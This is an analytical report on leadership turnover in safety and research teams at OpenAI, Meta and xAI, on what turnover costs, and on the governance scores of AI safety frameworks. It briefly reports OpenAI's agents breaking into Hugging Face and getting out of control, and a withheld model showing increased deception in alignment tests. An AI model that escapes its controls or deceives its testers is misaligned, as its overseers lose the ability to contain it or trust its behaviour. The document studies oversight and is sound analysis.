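A simple model shows how much experience a team loses through steady turnover. Suppose a team stays the same size by replacing everyone who leaves, and its members leave at a constant rate h a year, however long they have been there. The chance that someone hired r years ago is still there is then e^(−hr). In the long run, this is also the share of the team who have been there at least r years. If newcomers need r years to become fully productive, e^(−hr) is therefore the share of the team that is fully productive.

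If the job takes a year to learn (r = 1), the productive share is 74% when annual departures equal 30% of the team (h = 0.3) and 55% when they equal 60% (h = 0.6). If it takes two years, the shares fall to 55% and 30%. These figures overstate the loss of output because newcomers do some useful work. If newcomers do half as much as experienced staff and need a year to learn the job, the team produces 87% of its potential at the lower departure rate and 77% at the higher one. But the model leaves out the time that experienced staff spend training newcomers and any extra difficulty in replacing a team's leader.

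Growth dilutes experience in the same way. If the team also grows at a rate g, the productive share becomes e^(−(h+g)r). If a team doubles every year, half its members always have less than a year's service, even if nobody leaves. *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes David Robinson, who resigned in autumn 2026 after three and a half years, as saying he was by then "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". OpenAI grew from about 770 employees in late 2023 to several thousand by 2026, and that growth may explain more of his relative seniority than resignations do.

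### OpenAI's safety teams from 2023 to early 2026

OpenAI's record is the best documented, partly because many former employees have spoken publicly. It is also confusing, because the company has had at least five teams with similar names or overlapping duties.

| Team | Main job | Leaders | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling AI much more capable than people | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 |
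| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and society were prepared for AGI | Miles Brundage | OpenAI dissolved it in October 2024 |
| Mission Alignment | Keeping the company's work in line with its stated mission | Joshua Achiam | OpenAI dissolved it in February 2026 |
| Preparedness | Tests for catastrophic risks | Aleksander Mądry, then Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, then others | OpenAI denies a report that it disbanded the team in July 2026 |
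| Safety Systems | Safeguards and tests for models before and after release | Lilian Weng, then Johannes Heidecke, then Saachi Jain | OpenAI put it under a research executive in July 2026 |

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023 and gave it four years to solve the main technical problems. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. This was less generous than it sounded, because OpenAI was buying chips quickly. If its capacity doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 stock would be only 1.25% of the total by 2027. The announcement also gave no schedule, so the company could always say the team would get its chips later.

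Sutskever and Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. He also said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Later that month, Fortune cited several unnamed people who said the team had never received the share of computing power it was promised and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI hasn't published figures on how it allocated computing power, so outsiders can't check whether other teams faced similar refusals.

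The shortage came before the team's leaders resigned, so their departure can't have been its original cause. The shortage was more likely one of the reasons they left. But Sutskever had reportedly stayed away from the office after the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, so the team had probably lost its most powerful advocate six months before he resigned.

OpenAI moved the team's members into other research groups and put John Schulman, a co-founder, in charge of alignment, the work of making models pursue the goals their developers intend. In August 2024 Schulman left for Anthropic, which Leike had already joined. Fortune (2024) named seven more researchers in this field who had left OpenAI that year. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of about 30 people working on the long-term risks of AGI had gone. Even if those departures were spread over a full year, the rate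 would be about 60%, the higher of the two in the example above. Kokotajlo was not a neutral observer, since he had resigned in April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly, but the list of names makes his estimate believable. After Schulman left, nobody at OpenAI seems to have taken responsibility for the 20% promise.

The research continued, though in a somewhat different direction. In December 2024 OpenAI published *Deliberative Alignment*, which described how the company trained models to reason about written safety rules before answering. Two of its authors, Heidecke and Andrea Vallone, have since left, but two others, Jain and Mia Glaese, now run safety at OpenAI. The company has therefore lost less knowledge than a list of departures suggests.

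Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024. His team had worked on policies to help both the company and society at large (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). Obsolete quotes his view that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and reports that he left partly because of limits on what he could publish. OpenAI divided his staff among other teams. Campbell, who had worked with him, and Steven Adler, who had led research on dangerous capabilities, left within weeks. Adler later called the race to build AGI a very risky gamble (Fortune, 2025).

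OpenAI also closed Mission Alignment, which it had set up in September 2024, and called the change a routine reorganisation. *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* (Panda, 2026) says the team was meant to keep the company's models safe and trustworthy, and counts its closure as the second time that OpenAI disbanded a core safety unit. But the team had only six or seven members besides Achiam, OpenAI reassigned them all, and much of their work was about the company's mission rather than testing models. Closing it probably did much less damage than closing Superalignment, which had about 20 people doing technical research, although it left one fewer group responsible for asking whether OpenAI was keeping to its purpose.

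The Preparedness team changed leaders quickly. By April 2025 Candela, Mądry's successor, had left the post and was working as an intern on an OpenAI healthcare project. OpenAI said at the time that it had put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, a committee led by the long-serving employee Sandhini Agarwal. Agarwal left in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026), but the committee was still a sensible protection against turnover because a committee can outlast any one manager.

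### The merger of July 2026

That month the press called two different people OpenAI's safety chief. *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reported that the company was losing a safety chief on 24 July. *OpenAI再失一名元老！首席未來學家月底離職、服務逾9年、敢跟馬斯克拍桌* (莊) gave the same date for Achiam's departure. Achiam was by then chief futurist, studying the risks and benefits of AI for society, and did not run the company's safety tests. He said he had no particular reason for leaving and had been thinking about it for some time.

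Heidecke, whose resignation is the subject of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), was head of Safety Systems. He joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and took over from Weng in 2024, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). His work covered both training models to behave well and testing them for dangerous capabilities, so his departure mattered more to everyday safety work than Achiam's.

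Wired reported on 10 July that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff that the safety teams would report to Glaese, the head of alignment, in her role as vice president of research and safety. Jain became interim head of Safety Systems under her. Stan describes Glaese's post as newly created, though Weng had held the same title for a few months in 2024.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved the Preparedness team in July and moved its senior members to teams for particular risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson told ETV Bharat that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI that improves itself, all of whom reported to Jain (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The two accounts mostly agree on who does what, but differ on whether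 specialists who share a boss still make up a team. It matters more whether somebody is responsible for judging all the risks of a model together, and OpenAI's statement suggests that Jain is.

There is a reasonable case for the merger. Mark Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which put more demands on safety. According to Jackson Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, he wanted safety work to be part of model development. Researchers who work alongside the people training a model can correct a fault before training ends and see the model before other staff use it. Glaese can also move people from research to safety without negotiating with another department.

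*The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a newsletter article critical of the merger, points out that Glaese reports to Mark Chen. Chen's main job is to produce better models, so the safety staff now depend on someone who has reason to be unhappy when they delay a model. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA do the opposite and set up an independent technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for the shuttle's schedule.

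Both arguments can be right, because they concern different jobs. Making a model safer is easier from inside the research organisation, but whoever decides whether it is safe enough to release needs to be someone who loses nothing by refusing. Heidecke's organisation did both jobs, and OpenAI moved both under research.

It is too early to judge the reorganisation's results. According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in an attack that ran from 11 to 13 July, starting the day after Wired's story. The reorganisation is very unlikely to have caused the attack, but it meant that OpenAI dealt with the aftermath under an interim head of safety, while Heidecke, Achiam and Agarwal were all leaving.

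The September decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for the new structure, because the company acted on a problem its testers had found. Jain said the model had performed poorly on alignment tests and shown more deception, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. But OpenAI was under intense public scrutiny after the break-in, so the decision doesn't show whether Jain and Glaese could stop a launch under less scrutiny.

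### Robinson's essay

The press also seems to have overstated Robinson's title. One Mint article reported that OpenAI had promoted him in 2024 to lead its Safety Systems team, which was Heidecke's job. In his own essay, quoted in another Mint article, Robinson said he had led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch. He did this for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and also helped draft the Preparedness Framework.

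In *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, published in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, Robinson argued that OpenAI works by trial and error, releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He argued that this approach guarantees occasional failures, which get bigger as models become more capable. He thought developers should operate more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slower planning. He also wanted them to learn from safety experts in other fields and, before building much more capable models, to find ways of ensuring that models behave well when nobody is watching. He did not think rules alone would be enough, because he saw the main problem as a culture of extreme confidence.

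His job makes him a well-informed critic of how OpenAI prepares its launches. But his main example, the Hugging Face break-in, was already public, so the essay is more valuable for his judgement as an insider than for new facts. He acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but said the decision to speak out was his alone. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers over their handling of sensitive information, but no report has linked his resignation to the dismissals.

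OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure" and pauses training or holds models back when necessary. There is evidence for this, since OpenAI had paused some training that summer and had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra only days before the essay appeared. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, also said the company was strengthening security in its test environments, working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, would begin evaluating its models and safeguards on site.

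The reply doesn't really answer Robinson's argument, because the pauses in training came after OpenAI's agents had got out of control. A stronger defence would point to aviation, which learned from small failures, but Robinson claims that OpenAI's failures are no longer small.

### Departures at other developers

Anthropic has gained more well-known safety researchers from OpenAI than it has publicly lost. Vallone, who had studied how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress, joined Leike's team at Anthropic after leaving OpenAI in late 2025. Researchers who make such moves take their knowledge to a competitor, which is bad for OpenAI's safety work but not necessarily for safety overall.

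People have left Anthropic with warnings too. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter saying that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* quotes his remark that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Tech Brew (2026) reported that he planned to study poetry. His letter didn't name a decision he objected to, so it is hard to tell what it shows about Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, another Anthropic researcher, resigned that September and warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his shares vested, which makes money an unlikely motive.

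At xAI, a few resignations could remove much of the safety staff. CNN reported in January 2026 that three people on its small safety team had said they were leaving in the weeks before Grok began undressing people in photographs on a large scale. They gave no reasons, and the editing feature might have caused the same harm if they had stayed. The following month, a former employee told The Verge that safety was a "dead org" at xAI.

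Google DeepMind has had no comparable series of public resignations by safety leaders. Its safety staff may be more content, but some of its British employees also reportedly have contracts that bar them from joining a competitor for up to a year, which makes leaving harder. Outside DeepMind, Google forced out Timnit Gebru, co-lead of its AI ethics team, in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper, although it said she had resigned. It dismissed her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, two months later. Samy Bengio, the manager who had supported them, resigned in April 2021, which fits the idea that one departure encourages another.

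### What departures say about a company

A list of people who have left a company's safety teams can mix very different cases. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 because of its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed allowing pornographic content in ChatGPT, for allegedly discriminating against a male colleague. CNN (2026) reported that she told the Wall Street Journal the accusation was false, and that OpenAI said her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Neither case provides much evidence about how OpenAI tests for catastrophic risks.

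The number of departures may also be unremarkable. If 15% of the roughly 200 safety staff that Kolter mentioned left each year for ordinary reasons, that would be 30 people, so a dozen well-known departures over two years prove little. Turnover among the leaders is more striking, since none of the people who first led the five teams in the table was still leading one by August 2026. But OpenAI was also losing commercial leaders. Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026) lists the heads of revenue, marketing and the Sora video team among that year's departures, and at least two of the executives who stepped back did so because of their health. An unnamed source told Axios that the departures were a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders, though the article was mainly about commercial executives.

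Wealth and job offers also influence departures. OpenAI bought back nearly $7 billion of its shares in 2026, and people who have become rich can afford to retire, start a company or accept lower pay at a non-profit. Their resignations are therefore weaker evidence that they were alarmed about safety. Wealth may also make former employees more candid, because they have less to fear from a future employer.

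People who leave and explain why are not representative of the staff as a whole. Suppose that 20 of 200 safety staff think their company is reckless, and that 30% of these critics leave in a year but only 10% of the others do. Six critics and 18 others then leave. If half of the departing critics publish their reasons but only one of the others does, critics will have written three of the four published accounts, although they made up a tenth of the staff. Published accounts can also underrepresent critics. Until 2024 OpenAI required departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise it if they wanted to keep their vested shares, so some critics probably kept quiet.

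This bias affects how well the essays represent the opinions of the staff as a whole, but not whether a particular claim in them is true. OpenAI's records would show how many chips the Superalignment team requested and received, regardless of how Leike's former colleagues felt about the company.

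## What unstable leadership does to capability work

Besides leaders of its safety teams, OpenAI lost its chief scientist, chief technology officer and chief research officer between May and September 2024. Their main job had been to make the models better. Departures like these could slow model development as easily as they could weaken model testing.

### Where the time goes

New research leaders often change the technical direction. They may prefer another model design or think the company has been using the wrong training data. The new plan may well be better, but staff have to repeat much of the preparation because the small experiments behind the old plan are a poor guide to the new one.

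A change of plan can also mean abandoning a training run. Suppose a company has used 100,000 chips for 90 days at $2 per chip per hour. If it drops the model, it writes off $432 million of computing and three months of work. But that money is gone whether or not the company finishes the model, so continuing makes sense only if the result would be worth the remaining cost. A new leader may judge this better than the person who chose the design.

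Researchers who have trained very large models know things that seldom appear in papers, such as whether to restart a run or wait when its error rate suddenly jumps. They take this knowledge with them when they leave, so high turnover reduces the share of experienced people on a capability team, just as it does on a safety team.

Reorganisations take time even when nobody leaves. If everyone loses two weeks each time to finding out who their manager is and which projects will survive, four reorganisations a year use up 15% of working time.

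People who fear for their jobs may also make their results look better than they are. A chief executive who believes a weak model is strong has no reason to fix it.

### When a leading scientist dies

The best measurements of lost expertise come from the sudden deaths of eminent scientists. Azoulay and colleagues studied 112 life scientists who died while still active in research, at an average age of 57. All 112 came from a pool of 10,349 with outstanding funding, citations, patents or honours. The economists identified 5,267 of the dead scientists' co-authors at American medical schools. They matched nearly all of these to scientists with similar career stages and publication records whose own eminent co-authors were still alive. They then counted both groups' papers, giving more weight to those in frequently cited journals.

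The co-authors' output fell by 8.2% relative to the comparison group, though the fall took three or four years to become statistically significant. It was smaller, but still significant, when the economists excluded joint papers with the scientist who had died. With 47 co-authors for each eminent scientist, the loss equals nearly four co-authors' entire output, in addition to what the scientist would have published.

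The co-authors seem to have lost a source of ideas rather than a patron. Those who worked on topics similar to the dead scientist's suffered more than those who didn't, but co-authors of scientists with connections to funding panels did no worse than the rest.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) also found that after a leading scientist died, outsiders published more in that scientist's field, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. The working-paper version, which covered the fields of 452 scientists, put the increase in outsiders' papers at 8.6%. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the leader.

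Both effects could be larger at an AI developer. A head of research decides who gets chips, so their departure can free far more resources for a rival idea than a professor's death does. But unlike a professor who dies, a researcher who resigns often takes their ideas to a competitor. The damage would probably take less than three years to appear at AI companies, because AI researchers can often test an idea in weeks and don't depend on grants that last several years. If it took three years there too, the effects of the 2024 departures wouldn't be clear until 2027.

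### Managers of weapons programmes

Weapons programmes resemble large AI projects more closely in cost and complexity. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has long complained that their managers move on too soon. GAO's *Best Practices* (2005) reported that military programme managers generally left within three or four years, while managers at companies including Toyota, Siemens and Motorola had to stay until the end of a project. Sullivan (2009), in *Defense Acquisitions*, told Congress that a weapon often took 10 or 15 years to go from programme start to production, so a manager who made a bad estimate had usually left by the time anyone noticed. The Pentagon's heads of acquisition had lasted only about 20 months on average.

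Estimates of how long programme managers stay vary by a factor of two. Government Executive's *Defense acquisition chief requires program managers to sign tenure agreements* (2008) gives a GAO figure of about 17 months for 39 programmes. RAND, a research organisation, later calculated an average of 33.7 months from 370 completed terms. Counting unfinished terms may explain much of the gap. If every manager serves 34 months, those in post on a given day will have served 17 months on average.

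Politicians have repeatedly tried to lengthen these terms. In 1984 Congress required four-year tours, but an investigation later found that managers were staying less than two years, according to Acquisition Talk's *The problem of program manager tenure in DoD* (2023). One plausible reason, according to RAND, is that a long stay in one programme conflicts with what officers must do to win promotion.

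It is much less clear that short terms cause delays. Sullivan told Congress that 95 major programmes were an average of 21 months late and that their costs had grown by $295 billion in total. But Keith Snider, a former army officer at the Naval Postgraduate School, used official reports from 1997 to 2010 and found no significant correlation between managers' attributes, including their time in post, and the outcomes of their programmes (*An Analysis of the Relationship Between the Professionalism of Defense Acquisition Program Managers ...*, 2011). RAND, however, cites a 2008 thesis on space systems that linked longer terms to lower cost growth.

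Snider's result doesn't prove that turnover is harmless, because most managers served fairly short terms, which makes any benefit of a long one hard to detect. They also had little power. GAO found that they couldn't veto new requirements and had little control over their money or staff, and the managers named unstable requirements and funding as their biggest obstacles. GAO put much of the blame on starting programmes before their technology was ready. The navy's DD(X) destroyer entered development with only 3 of its 12 critical technologies mature, and its estimated development cost more than quintupled. An upgrade of the C-5 transport aircraft began with all 11 mature and overran by 2%.

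The head of research at an AI developer has much more of the power these managers lacked, so losing one should matter more. The usual example of what continuity can achieve is the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, whose 20 division heads averaged 20 years of technical experience, according to Acquisition Talk. But people cite that programme because it succeeded, and there is no list of failed programmes with long-serving managers to compare it with.

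GAO's findings on honesty may be more useful for AI developers than its figures on tenure. Weapons programmes competed for money every year, so their managers had reasons to give optimistic estimates, put off tests and suppress bad news. A similar temptation may have affected Meta in 2025.

### Meta

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, ranked an experimental version of Llama 4 second. The version developers could download came 32nd, according to Skila AI. Meta had disclosed that its entry was experimental and tuned for conversation, but people who looked only at the ranking could easily have missed this.

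Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit", The Decoder reported. He said the team had used different versions of the model for different tests. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran Meta's generative AI group, had blamed differences between cloud services when outsiders couldn't reproduce the results, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*. LeCun had reasons to be harsh, since he was leaving to found his own company and had recently been put under a much younger executive, but the evidence for the gap between the two rankings doesn't depend on his account. Nobody has shown that the team was trying to impress Mark Zuckerberg rather than the public.

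According to LeCun, Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. It then made very large pay offers to hire researchers from OpenAI and other rivals. In August The Information reported that Meta was planning its fourth reorganisation of AI work in six months, and in October Meta cut about 600 jobs in the division. LeCun's departure became public in November. Olson (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg Picks Groupthink Over AI Godfather*, saw the departure as a sign that Zuckerberg had stopped looking for the next breakthrough and was copying ChatGPT.

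The new division introduced its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. Meta had updated Llama 3 three times in the year before Llama 4, but in the year after Llama 4 it released no comparable language model. It had previewed Behemoth, the largest version of Llama 4, but still hadn't released it. Meta's models therefore probably fell further behind for several months.

But Muse Spark scored far above its predecessor, Llama 4, and close behind the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on an index that the company Artificial Analysis compiles from several tests. Meta released a model with public weights, Muse Glimmer, that August. In September Zuckerberg said Meta had also delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, so Meta's release dates don't show exactly how quickly the new division was working.

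Turnover followed Llama 4's failure but may also have contributed to it. Business Insider reported in May 2025 that only three of the 14 people who wrote the first Llama paper, published two years earlier, still worked at Meta. The same month, before Wang arrived, the Wall Street Journal reported that engineers were struggling to improve Behemoth enough to justify releasing it. The reorganisation therefore seems to have ended a project that was already failing.

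### xAI

Musk founded xAI in 2023 with 11 other people. Three of them had left by the end of 2025, including Igor Babuschkin, who started an investment firm that August. The other eight left in the first three months of 2026. SentiSense's *All 11 xAI Founders Left, Elon Musk Rebuilds After Leadership Exodus* reports that two of them, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, left within 24 hours of each other in February. Manuel Kroiss, who led pretraining, the first stage of building a model, was among the last to leave, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026).

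SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI that February in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion. About a month later, according to Fortune, Musk announced that he was rebuilding xAI from the ground up and compared the process to an earlier one at Tesla. The same day, Guodong Zhang, the co-founder who oversaw image generation, said he had left, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026).

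The departures from xAI before 2026 did little visible damage to its capability work. The company released Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 in July. ARC Prize, a non-profit that tests models on visual puzzles, scored Grok 4 at about 16% on the second version of its test, nearly double the previous best for a commercial model. In November, Grok 4.1 briefly led LMArena, which ranks models by user votes.

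The record since then is more mixed. In March 2026 Musk admitted that Grok was behind Google, Anthropic and OpenAI at coding, and said xAI aimed to catch up by the middle of the year, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk admits xAI "was not built right first time around"*. xAI hired two executives from Cursor, a coding-tools start-up that SpaceX later bought. On 12 August xAI released Grok 4.6, which by its own assessment matched GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. OpenAI and Anthropic both released newer models within a month.

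Musk had promised Grok 5 for the end of 2025, but xAI was still on version 4.6 the following August. He had already moved the date to early 2026 before most of the co-founders left, and he is well known for setting optimistic dates at his other companies, so it is unclear how much of the delay the departures caused.

### OpenAI

OpenAI is the hardest case for the view that instability slows capability work. Its progress sped up while its research leaders were leaving, as measured by the Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks.

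| Model | Epoch score | Points gained per year since the previous row | Some research leaders who left in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 125.8 | | |
| o1, December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 | Ilya Sutskever, John Schulman, Mira Murati, Bob McGrew |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150 | 12 | Liam Fedus, Shengjia Zhao |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 167 | 16 | Jerry Tworek |

The score for o1 is weak evidence that these people were replaceable, because OpenAI had done much of the work on it before they left. Astra is a better test because it came out almost two years after Murati and McGrew resigned. Epoch scored it at 97.6% on the hardest tier of its mathematics benchmark. In July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on an earlier version of the problems.

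The replacements help explain this. Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI since 2017, and Mark Chen, who succeeded McGrew, had joined in 2018. They continued to train models to reason at length, an approach Sutskever had helped start. OpenAI kept its technical direction despite losing many of its leaders, whereas Meta changed its leaders and its technical direction at the same time.

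In December 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 was behind schedule after at least two large training runs had fallen short of expectations. The newspaper mentioned the departures but also described a more basic problem, a shortage of good training data. In the end GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4, less than the 33 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

However, OpenAI's lead over its rivals has shrunk. No other developer clearly matched GPT-4 for about a year. In early September 2026, Artificial Analysis scored Astra level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and later that month it ranked Claude Opus 5.5 above both. By then, several former OpenAI researchers had worked for Anthropic. A company can therefore lose its lead through departures even while its models keep improving, and the industry may lose very little.

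### What the three companies can show

It is hard to tell from these histories how much of each result came from management and how much from money and computing power. Meta's capital spending rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to about $72 billion in 2025, so extra chips may have contributed as much to Muse Spark as Wang did. Epoch ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026. Computing power on that scale could hide a good deal of damage from the loss of the co-founders.

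The comparison would also fail to detect an effect as large as the one among life scientists. An 8% slowdown from OpenAI's recent pace would reduce its gains on Epoch's index by about 1.3 points a year, and two editions of Epoch's tables differ by 0.4 points for a single model, o1. The scores rule out a collapse in OpenAI's capability work, but not a moderate loss.

Meta's recovery is weak evidence that its new leaders are better than the old ones. Companies tend to replace people after an unusually bad result, and because such results are rare, the next result will probably be better even if the new people are no more able. Wang may have sped work up, as new leaders sometimes do, but one good model after one bad one is not enough to tell.

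All three companies also survived, which makes turnover look safer than it is. Inflection AI had raised about $1.5 billion to compete with OpenAI. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of its three co-founders and most of its staff, and Inflection turned to selling AI services to businesses. Musk could carry on after losing 11 co-founders because he had SpaceX's money and a huge stock of chips, which few start-ups have.

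### Why safety work may suffer more

The record is consistent with the claim that instability harms safety work more than capability work, but doesn't establish that claim. OpenAI's models improved faster and faster during the years when the company dissolved the Superalignment team and apparently left nobody responsible for the promise of 20% of its computing power. xAI is less informative because its safety team was already small when the co-founders left.

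Part of the contrast arises because models have public benchmark scores, while no index records how many flaws their testers missed. OpenAI's safety research may have held up better than the list of departures suggests, as its capability work did.

There is still good reason to expect unstable leadership to harm capability work less than safety work, because a decline in capability shows up in benchmarks and revenue, which gives the company a reason to fix it. Outsiders noticed Llama 4's weaknesses within days, and Meta committed about $14 billion to a remedy within ten weeks. When the Superalignment team lost its leaders, OpenAI did not fall in any ranking and probably lost few customers. A new head of capability research can also see from rivals' scores what the next model has to beat, while a new head of safety has to decide what is safe enough and then persuade colleagues who want to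 launch.

Some capability work is vulnerable for the same reason. Long-term research of the kind LeCun favoured also has few customers or benchmarks, and the job cuts of October 2025 included Meta's long-term research group. Some safety work, however, has quick and visible results. xAI restricted Grok's image editing within weeks because users and regulators could see what it was producing. Instability probably does the most harm to work whose neglect nobody notices for years, which includes much of the testing for rare but catastrophic failures.

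## Internal checks and outside obligations meant to restrain executives

A company that has stopped looking for rare failures won't learn of the lapse from customers or benchmarks, so someone needs to be responsible for noticing it. At an AI developer this could be a safety team, a risk officer, an internal auditor, an employee who objects, an outside evaluator or a regulator. Those closer to the chief executive see more of the work but are easier to overrule.

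Multiple checks offer much less protection if one person can disable them all. Suppose six checks each miss 30% of dangerous problems, independently of one another. Only about one problem in 1,400 would get past all six. But if there is a 10% chance that the chief executive has disabled all six, the chance that a problem gets through is at least 10%, and a seventh check that the chief executive can also disable won't bring it below that.

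### Safety teams and risk officers

A safety team sees the model, the test results and often the training data. It often reports to an executive who also wants to launch products, as at OpenAI since the merger of July 2026. The team can recommend a delay but usually can't impose one. An executive can weaken the team by giving it less time or fewer chips.

A separate risk function collects test results and advises management on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It doesn't build or test models itself. The US Federal Reserve requires a large bank's chief risk officer to report to the board's risk committee as well as the chief executive, so that the chief executive can't be the only person told about problems.

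*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that only one of 12 developers, Anthropic, described such an officer in any detail. Under the May 2025 version of its framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approved training and deployment decisions and made the final determination with the chief executive. It was unclear whether the officer's job was to make decisions or to challenge them, and someone who has approved a launch is badly placed to criticise it.

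OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews test reports and makes recommendations. But OpenAI's framework lets the company's leaders decide without the group's participation, so the group can't stop a launch that the leaders want. The board's safety committee can stop a launch if it hears about the problem in time.

### Internal audit

An internal audit unit checks whether controls work and reports to the board rather than to the managers it checks. Its staff can find out whether testers followed a rule, such as one requiring them to isolate a model from the internet, without having to judge whether the model is dangerous. Auditors can't normally stop work, but they can tell the directors things that a chief executive would rather withhold.

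In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit at the telephone company WorldCom, was investigating suspicious accounting entries when the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, asked her to postpone the audit. She went to the head of the board's audit committee instead, and WorldCom soon disclosed $3.8 billion of false accounting. Cooper reported to Sullivan on everyday matters. This reporting line is a common weakness of internal audit, because an executive who controls the auditors' pay and budget can keep the unit small or busy with harmless subjects.

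Few AI developers promise an internal audit of their safety work. Seven of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined scored zero on this, including those of OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because its framework was subject to the company's ordinary internal audit, but it wasn't clear whether the auditors would examine the risks or only check whether staff had followed procedure.

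### What the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published the study in December 2025 and have since revised it. A framework got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% for an exemplary commitment. Identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process each counted for a quarter of the total.

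Decision-making made up 25% of the governance score. Advice and challenge, audit, and oversight made up 20% each, culture 10% and transparency 5%. Half of the oversight score depended on having a board committee that covers all decisions about risk, and half on having another governing body outside the board. The audit score was split evenly between internal and external audit. The culture score averaged leaders' stated commitment, the staff's everyday attention to risk, and employees' freedom to speak up.

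Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Governance scores ranged from 7% to 49%. The table gives the results for the five companies the study counted as leading developers.

| Developer | Overall | Governance | Oversight | Audit | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 50% | 50% | 63% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 45% | 25% | 20% |
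| Meta | 21% | 15% | 0% | 5% | 3% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 5% | 10% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 0% | 10% | 58% |

A company that matched the best of the 12 assessed on every criterion would score 75% for governance, far above the median of 20%. Better governance wouldn't require new science, since banks and airlines have had risk officers and auditors for decades. But the overall ranking is a poor guide to whether anyone can restrain a chief executive, because internal audit makes up only 2.5% of the total score.

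A published policy isn't proof of practice either. xAI had the second-highest culture score of all 12 companies, mostly because its framework promised to protect whistleblowers and said that it might survey employees about coming developments. A few months later, a former employee called safety at xAI a "dead org". A company may also do more than it promises. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scores measure what companies wrote. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came second for governance. G42 doesn't build the most capable models, so ambitious promises are less of a burden for it.

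### Internal deployment

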